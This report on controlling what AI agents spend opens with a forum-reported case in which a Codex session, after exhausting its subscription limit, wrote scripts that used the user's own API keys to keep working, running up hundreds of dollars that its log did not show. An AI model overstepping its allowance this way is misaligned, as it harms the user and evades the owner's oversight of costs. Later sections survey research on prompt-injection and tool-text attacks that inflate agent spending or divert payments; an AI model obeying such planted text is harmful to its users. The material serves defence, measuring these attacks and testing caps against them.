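In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, the user dev112 describes an agent that reached its limit and kept working on money from another source. The user writes that they split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a subscription with a usage limit, and each had instructions to keep working until it finished its share.

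One session used up its allowance while working in a folder that contained OpenAI and Google API keys for the user's own application. The agent wrote programs that called the models directly with these keys and could switch between the two companies. On 19 July, the OpenAI key was charged about $453 for 1,917 requests and 62 million tokens. The Google key also incurred charges, but the user couldn't separate them from the application's normal traffic.

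The user's instructions banned the ChatGPT website but didn't mention paid API calls, because the user never expected the agent to make any. In a comment on the post, another user argues that the model was less at fault than the set-up, in which "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost".

The agent's log didn't show the spending because Codex had only started a program, and that program made the calls. The user discovered them on the billing page. A budget tracker inside the agent would also have missed them, since it counts only the calls that pass through the harness.

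A user's OpenAI bill for July came to $812.47, although the user had set a monthly limit of $600. The user's post doesn't make clear whether the option to enforce that limit was on. Without it, the limit would only have triggered alerts, and the user says it behaved that way.

The job might have stopped when the prepaid balance ran out, but the account was set to recharge automatically. During the incident it charged the user's card three times, for a total of $329.25, which was below the user's recharge limit of $600 a month.

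Automatic recharging removes the main protection of prepayment. In Google's example, the account adds $100 whenever the balance drops below $30. An agent that spends $10 a minute would trigger a $100 charge to the card every ten minutes, or $600 an hour. Google recommends the feature because it prevents interruptions in service, but an operator needs an interruption when an agent is out of control. Google Cloud's *How billing works in Gemini Enterprise* mentions a monthly limit on these charges. An operator who uses automatic recharging should probably treat that limit as the real budget.

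The Codex case also differs from bandits with knapsacks, where play stops when any budget runs out. The subscription budget ran out, but the agent wrote a new option that used other money, so the job continued. A regret bound for the original options would be meaningless after that.

A company can have several separate budgets with one provider. OpenAI, for instance, keeps the monthly budget for a ChatGPT workspace separate from API spending, so a cap on one doesn't limit the other. To set a firm limit on total spending, an operator has to cap every account the agent can reach and add the caps together.

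### Reserving money before each call

Reserving money before the agent spends it solves the problem of late figures. Khan's program does this for single calls, and Mohammadi's ledger does it for irreversible actions. To hold a firm cap, the program has to reserve the most a call could cost, given the prompt's length and the answer's maximum length. It also has to check the remaining budget and reserve the money in a single step that no other copy of the agent can interrupt. When the response arrives, the program can calculate the actual cost from the token counts and release the rest without waiting for the provider's bill.

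If the developer with $1 left sent 50 requests at once, the first would reserve the dollar and the program would refuse the other 49. If each call's maximum cost is correct and every call goes through the program, spending can't exceed the cap, even if the provider's bill arrives late.

This protection also blocks some work. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. If the 20 copies in the example each reserve $5 for a $1 call, they hold $100 in reservations together. Once they have spent $400, there isn't enough left for all 20 to work at the same time. At $450 only ten can run, and at $490 only two. The last $96 takes about 35 minutes to spend instead of ten, and the final $4 stays unspent because it doesn't cover another reservation.

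The delay gets much worse if the program waits for the provider's bill before it releases a reservation. If the bill is ten minutes late, each $5 reservation stays locked for 12 minutes. To work at full speed, the 20 copies would need 120 open reservations, or $600, more than the entire budget. The late bill no longer causes overspending, but it slows the agents from the start.

Operators can reserve less money for each call by lowering the maximum answer length, though this may cut off some useful answers. They could also reserve less than the maximum cost, such as an amount that covers 99% of calls, and set aside a small sum for the rest. The cap would then very likely hold, but a long loop of unusually expensive calls could still break it.

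A server has no maximum cost until somebody sets an end time, so it needs a different kind of reservation. A server that costs $2 an hour and shuts down automatically after six hours needs a $12 reservation. If an agent with a $100 cap kept creating such servers, the program would block the ninth.

None of this limits what the agent can spend without going through the program. The Codex session would have bypassed the reservations just as it bypassed the subscription limit, because its scripts contacted the providers directly. The operator therefore has to keep the real API keys in the program that makes the reservations, where the agent can't read them. Any other key the agent can read needs its own hard limit, enforced by the provider.

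## Attacks that make an agent spend: 2025 and 2026

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of overspending that the accounting agent caused by accident. Some attackers want to exhaust the budget so that the agent stops serving its owner, and others want to divert the money to themselves. Exhausting a budget usually causes unusually high use that shows up in records, while a diverted payment can look like an ordinary purchase.

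OWASP, a security nonprofit, describes the first problem in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in its list of top risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and calls the attack "denial of wallet" when the aim is financial harm. It recommends measures including limits on input size, request rates, running time and queued actions. Most of its examples involve a user who sends too many requests or very demanding ones. In most of the attacks below, however, an honest user sends one ordinary request and the attacker controls a web page or tool that the agent consults, so a limit on requests per user does little to stop them.

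### Exhausting the budget

Providers charge for the reasoning a model does before it answers, although users often can't see it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid demanding but irrelevant puzzles in documents that models consulted. On one set of easy questions, OpenAI's o1 used about 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. On tasks that already needed more reasoning, the increase was at most twelvefold. Three coding agents used between 1.1 and 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, and their programs still passed every test.

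Newer models weren't more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, those tokens cost about 20 cents a question. Attackers can also plant backdoors in the model itself. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews these hidden triggers, which make a model reason for much longer than it needs to.

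A single answer has a maximum length, so an attacker can do more damage by multiplying the agent's calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this by changing only the text of tools in a simulated agent. Across six models, the attack multiplied output by 66 to 658, with Mistral Large at the top of that range, producing 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87. The agents still usually finished the task, and monitoring programs flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. Legitimate jobs on the same hardware slowed to about half their normal speed.

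A tool can cause an agent to make extra calls even when its output is accurate. In *OverServe* (2026), a status tool gave correct reports on background work that kept changing. The agent made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and stopped only because it reached its limit of 40 turns. When nothing changed, it needed five calls.

Tool results that stay in the conversation also cost money again at every later step. If each result adds m tokens, N model calls process

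extra input = m · N(N − 1)/2

With 1,000 tokens per result, this is 45,000 tokens for ten calls and 190,000 for twenty. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on six model families in *Persistent Billable State* (2026). The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, and the most expensive session without an attack cost 2.5 cents. The comparison is rough because it includes only nine sessions without an attack, and those had a different task.

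### Diverting the money

A signed mandate shows that the user authorised a payment, but not that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a merchant whose product text influences which item a shopping agent ranks first under Google's AP2, yet the resulting mandates are still valid. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 33 weaknesses on three live platforms. In one, a service description led agents to send the user's payment to the attacker's account, though the signatures were valid and the log looked normal. The attack worked on several widely used commercial models, but the small Claude 3 Haiku refused.

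Other attacks make the agent overpay. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), altered images made one shopping agent pick the more expensive of two items in 82% of cases, compared with 4% without them. The attacker had full access to the model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a manipulated agent paid $49.99 after seeing a price of $13.71.

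Models differ widely in how easily sellers can mislead them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market where some businesses put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulator. Sellers could also gain an advantage without deception by making the first offer, which all the models favored and accepted 60% to 100% of the time.

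A seller can also cheat an agent without lying about who it is, and checking the seller's identity doesn't help against this. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) includes six such frauds among its twenty types, ranging from charging more than the listed price to delivering a cheaper service than the agent paid for.

### Which attacks the theory covers

The theory's adversary can set any rewards, and any costs up to a known maximum, but it can't alter the meter, the list of options or the rule by which the learner chooses. Text on a web page, however, can change how a language model chooses.

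| Attack | What the attacker changes | Does the theory cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | the cost of a call | yes, if reasoning and answer have a length limit |
| More calls or padded results | the cost of a task | yes, if each task has a spending limit |
| Overcharging by a genuine seller | the cost of a purchase | yes, if each purchase has a price limit |
| Delivering less than the agent paid for | the true reward, but not the one the agent records | no |
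| Sending the payment to a new account | the list of options | no |
| Misleading product text or images | how the agent reads or ranks its options | no |

The theory applies to draining attacks only after the operator has limited what each task can cost, because otherwise there is no known maximum. A higher limit weakens the guarantee. Ignoring lower-order losses, the two-player pricing method guarantees half the benchmark if a task can cost at most $1, but only a tenth if it can cost $5, because the $500 then covers only 100 tasks at the maximum cost.

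An attack can do a lot of damage even when the agent has a strong regret guarantee. Regret compares the agent with a benchmark that faces the same inflated costs, so the agent can have low regret while both earn very little. Ordinary regret is also misleading if the attacker reacts to what the agent does.

Operators can make the theory apply to some of the other attacks. If the payment system accepts only payees on a fixed list, an attacker can't add an account of its own. AP2 mandates can include a price limit and a list of permitted merchants, which together would stop a redirected payment. They wouldn't stop a listed merchant from persuading the agent to buy a worse product below the limit.

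### An attacker with 100 tasks

Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the 1,000 tasks and makes each of them cost $5. The agent can't recognise these tasks and gets no successes from them. The attacker can use up

100 × $5 = $500

which is the whole budget. If the operator stops every task at $1, the attacker can use up only 100 × $1 = $100.

| Limits | When the attacked tasks arrive | Money lost to the attack | Average successes |
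|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, $500 in total | – | $0 | 587.5 |
| $500 in total | first | $500 | 0 |
| $500 in total | spread evenly | $263 | 278 |
| $500 in total and $1 per task | any time | $100 | 497.5 |

In the third row, the agent keeps its usual mixture of cheap and strong calls and runs out of money after about 526 tasks. In the last row, it has $400 left for the 900 honest tasks and switches to 275 strong calls and 625 cheap ones.

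The total cap keeps the operator's spending to at most $500 in every row, but in the worst case the agent completes none of the work that money was meant to pay for. A cap on each task limits the loss of both money and work. Based on the linear program's dual values, each attacked task reduces the number of successes by at most 0.275 for the task itself and 0.625 for the dollar spent on it. The total is at most 0.9 successes per attacked task, or 90 for all 100.

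A spending cap has to cover everything the agent spends on a task, including retries, because an attacker can get around a per-call cap by splitting a large cost into many small ones. With a limit of 10 cents per call, an agent that makes 40 calls on one task, as in *OverServe*, could still spend $4.

A tighter cap can make the agent fail more honest tasks. With a cap of $0.50 per task, the attacker could use up only $50, but the agent could no longer call the strong model. Using only cheap calls, it would average 360 successes on the 900 honest tasks, fewer than with the $1 cap. The right cap depends on how much honest tasks cost, which is hard to predict.

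### Limits that stop honest work

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with four checks that run before each model call and limit the size of the conversation, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and total spending. Together, the checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay. The growth check stopped most of them, and it wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 legitimate runs.

A fixed limit of five consecutive rounds of tool use did much worse, interrupting all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied that limit only to conversations that were growing suspiciously, it interrupted none, although the separate 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven.

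Late interruptions are especially wasteful. In another test, a fixed limit of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 workflows after each had passed nine of its ten milestones. A schedule that released up to 16 cents after verified progress stopped none. It also allowed more spending, so the test doesn't show whether the progress checks or the extra money helped.

Agents can also shorten old tool results instead of stopping. On tasks that required earlier results, agents that kept short summaries succeeded on 10 of 12 tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents that deleted the results succeeded on 2 of 12 with each provider.

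*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter system. Before each call, the system sets aside the maximum number of tokens the call could use. Each part of a task gets one token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying or starting again. If something goes wrong, the agent can draw on a small reserve of tokens that all parts share. The table compares agents with and without these limits under the strongest version of each attack, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

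| Attack | Tokens saved by the limits | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 22.5% | 14 percentage points lower |
| One oversized tool result | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Repeated false errors | 5.1% | 5 points higher |

When they weren't under attack, the agents completed 76% of tasks whether or not the limits were in place. Under attack, they completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery fund, depending on the type of attack, and only 21% to 31% without it. A budget that only stops the agent saves money but leaves most of the work unfinished, which is what an attacker trying to disable the agent wants.

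Chen and colleagues assume that no call uses more tokens than its reservation, which is close to the theory's assumption of a known maximum cost. Their attacker, like the theory's, can't alter the spending records or bypass the program that keeps them.

But caps don't identify an attack. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack adapted to limits on tokens and tool calls by using as much of the allowance as possible. Filtering out the attacker's text is also difficult. Three commercial or open-source detectors missed the puzzles that Kumar and colleagues hid. When the puzzle was closely tied to the document, having another model remove irrelevant text eliminated the extra reasoning, but it also removed useful information, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures).

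### The cost of catching dishonest sellers

Diversion is harder to detect because the amounts can be normal. Srivastava and Paul set their detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and the detectors flagged 6.5% in the test. At that setting, they caught nearly all repeated charges but did no better than chance on eight of the twenty types of fraud. They caught only 3% of overcharging sellers, who charged 15% to 70% extra. About one honest purchase in seven also cost over 15% more than the quote. To catch more overcharging, the detectors would have had to refuse about a fifth of honest traffic.

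The test traffic was synthetic, though based on records of real payments, and both researchers work for the company behind the detectors.

Human review is often too expensive for payments this small. The median payment in the company's records was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much. Even at 10 cents per review, running the system would cost more than the total value of the payments it protects. With $1 reviews, the system would break even at a median payment of about 5 cents. For smaller payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent only after enough evidence has built up. They also expect better results from comparing each charge with the seller's advertised price, since a seller can raise that price only by raising it for every buyer.
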